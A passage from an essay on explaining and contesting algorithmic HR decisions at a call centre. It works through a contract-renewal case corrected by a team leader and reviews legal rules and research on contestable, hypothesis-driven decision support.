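"Law" here mostly means the AI Act's rules on instructions and oversight. These apply from December 2027 and concern whoever the employer assigns to oversee the system. The GDPR's rules on accuracy and review also support showing the inputs, but neither law clearly requires the employer to show the shift records on screen.

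Experiments support only part of the list. Some lenders rejected an unfair recommendation once they saw that race and gender had affected it, but bar charts did not help people tell good advice from bad. No experiment seems to have tested the whole list. The case for including the shift records, which would save this agent's contract, rests mainly on argument rather than experiments.

Most explanations omit the reason a factor is allowed to count in the decision. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use "justification" to mean the reasons for accepting a decision. They find that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act explicitly requires a justification.

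A justification can also include the arguments against a rule. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) includes two sample information sheets for an Austrian system that would have rated jobseekers' employability. One sheet gives points for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. A call-centre sheet on absence might say that colleagues have to cover for absent agents, but also that an absence total doesn't distinguish illness from skipping work. The team leader would then know what to ask HR. This is a position paper about explanations for the people affected by decisions, so it doesn't show that managers would use such a sheet.

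### The team leader's challenge

Suppose the team leader opens the explanation on 20 June. It lists the 11 recorded absences beside the agent's shifts, and on eight of those dates the agent was taking calls. The team leader corrects the number of absences from 11 days to 3. The estimate falls to 0.55, and the recommendation changes to renewal.

The team leader should also look for errors in the agent's favour, so they check the quality score against the marked calls and find it correct. The three remaining absences need no further check, because excluding any of them could only lower the estimate. The figure of 13 models out of 20 no longer applies, because all 20 used the wrong total.

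The list of facts that the model leaves out then reminds the team leader of the complaints queue. This agent's renewal no longer depends on that point, but colleagues' renewals might, so it belongs in the written reasons:

> I am renewing this contract. The attendance record shows 11 days of absence, but the shift and call records show that the agent worked on 8 of them. With the correct figure of 3 days, the estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.55, below the limit of 0.60. HR needs to correct the record. The model also doesn't account for call type. This agent handles complaints, where calls average 9.6 minutes, so this agent's average of 9.4 is normal. Please check the scores of the other complaint handlers.

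Someone at head office could verify every statement in this note within a few minutes. The note also lists two requested corrections, which an explanation alone wouldn't produce. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) points out that the usual requirements for explainable systems don't include correcting the AI when someone exposes a fault.

The reasons would be harder to write if all 11 absences were genuine. The recommendation would stand, and the team leader would have to argue from the complaints queue alone. Six of the ten earlier complaint handlers with similar scores did well. Under the company's weighting of the two mistakes, renewing such agents is worthwhile if more than 40% of them do well, so the 60% rate supports renewal.

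However, ten people is a small sample. Even if complaint handlers were no different from other agents with these scores, a group of ten would include four or fewer low performers about 7% of the time. Managers may also have renewed only the most promising complaint handlers. The team leader could still reasonably renew, but should write in the note that the evidence is limited and that the decision goes against the system's advice.

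### Other designs for contesting a decision

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021) presents a system in which people contest decisions by appealing to norms. Their interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision, according to Freiesleben and colleagues. At the call centre, an agent might cite the rule that disability-related absence doesn't count. The employer would then have to show that it had followed the rule or that a stronger one applied, not just that absence had raised the score.

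Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to implement, because the tool needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. The call centre would have to decide in advance whether working on complaints outweighs long calls. If it knew that, it could probably have included call type in the model. The less ambitious explanation in the table states the rule for each factor and leaves the weighing to the team leader.

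*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) reviews 92 papers and sets out a broader set of 21 criteria, several of which support items in the table. An explanation should show how someone can contest the decision, and people should be able to challenge intermediate data, causal assumptions and model parameters as well as the result. A challenge must also be able to change the outcome. An explanation cannot meet other criteria, such as protection from retaliation, which depend on the organisation.

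Moreira and colleagues also combine eight properties of a system into a score from 0 to 1. Explainability has a weight of 0.30, and ease of contesting has a weight of only 0.07. The call centre's formula would get the full 0.30 because people can read it, even if the team leader never saw the shift records. In principle, a system could get full marks on six of the eight properties and score 0.81 without letting anyone contest anything.

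They admit that the scoring relies on subjective assessments, and it is also easy to get wrong. In their example of a hospital's X-ray system, one set of improvements raises the score from 0.551 to 0.927, but that total includes full marks for openness, which they rated 1 out of 2. The correct total is 0.867. An employer would probably learn more by going through the criteria one at a time.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, goes further and proposes that decision tools stop giving recommendations. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. He argues that most decision tools resemble Bluster because they explain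 only the machine's choice, even if they make people wait for the recommendation.

His prototype for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and shows the evidence for and against whichever the doctor selects. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin images. At the call centre, a team leader who proposed renewal would see that an average team member has a 31% chance of being a low performer. As evidence against renewal, the leader would see that this agent's long calls multiply the odds of low performance by 2.5, the absences by 1.6 and the quality score by 1.2.

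Miller supports the design with research on how people decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. His approach could also lead managers to consider more options. A yes-or-no recommendation draws attention away from a three-month extension or a move to another queue, either of which might suit this agent better.

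However, Miller's screen would still show the false absences as evidence against renewal. He also concedes that people may ignore evidence, as they do explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort than reading a recommendation. He therefore suggests this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. That would include a manager deciding one contract renewal, but not one deciding forty in an afternoon.

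An employer can get much of the benefit of removing the score by asking managers for a provisional view before showing them the recommendation. Removing the score would deprive managers of advice that may be better than their own judgement, at least if the score is well calibrated.

### Overload, cost and trade secrets

The full table is too long for someone with forty cases. Couriers became less accepting when an explanation combined two kinds of information, and most participants in the student experiment missed an instruction hidden in theirs. But people also avoid optional explanations that might be unwelcome, so the employer should not hide the most important items behind a link. The first view could be:

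> The renewal is due on 30 June. The agent has a handling time of 9.4 minutes and a quality score of 82, and was absent on 11 days, which are listed here beside the agent's shifts. The model does not use call type or reasons for absence. Is any figure wrong or misleading?

Once the team leader has answered, the screen would add:

> The system recommends against renewal (estimate 0.68, limit 0.60). With 6 days of absence, it would recommend renewal.

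The remaining items would be available on request. The first view leaves out the chart of factors that raised or lowered the score because that chart is less likely than the shift records to expose an error. If an agent would lose their job, the team leader should have to open the remaining items before signing.

The time required is moderate. If the team leader spends ten minutes on each of the 14 recommendations against renewal and one minute on each of the other 26 cases, the work takes 166 minutes, which is 46 minutes more than the two hours available. The employer also has to connect the attendance system to the shift records, but only once. Training 20 models takes little computation for a formula with three features but could take a lot for a large model. An employer that needs to cut back could drop the agreement figure first, since disagreement among models does not by itself show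 which decision is right.

Trade secrecy affects fewer items than providers may suggest. The employer already has the input records, the renewal policy, the past results and the threshold it chose. Only the contributions, the tests with other values and some facts about the model's design reveal much about the provider's product. The employer can require team leaders to keep these confidential, and the provider can limit the test results to "renew" or "do not renew".

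Moreira and colleagues' criteria require an organisation to justify and disclose any limit on what people can contest, including limits that protect intellectual property. If the provider withholds the contributions, the screen should show that they are withheld and why. Refusing even to list the model's features is more serious, because the team leader then can't know that call type is missing. An employer should not use a system with undisclosed features to decide whether people keep their jobs.

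### A smaller explanation for a shift swap

Suppose an agent wants to exchange a Thursday evening shift for a colleague's morning shift, and the software recommends refusing. The team leader needs only the recommendation, the inputs with their dates, the rule and the way to override:

> The system recommends refusing this swap. Thursday evening needs two agents trained for complaints, and the swap would leave only one, according to the training records of 1 June and today's roster. You can approve the swap until noon on Wednesday.

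A team leader who knows that the colleague finished the training last week can approve the swap in seconds. Error rates and a comparison of 20 models would not help the team leader decide.

Moreira and colleagues likewise match safeguards to risk and to how much people rely on the AI. They put automated scheduling tools in the lowest category, where speed and basic transparency are enough. But they list HR screening tools under both medium and high levels of required contestability, so their categories don't settle every case.

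The type of decision also doesn't always show how much is at stake. A refused swap may be a minor nuisance to one agent but leave another without childcare, so the short explanation needs a link to a fuller one and a way for the agent to describe the consequences. The employer should also count refusals, because five in a month could harm an agent as much as a bad appraisal.
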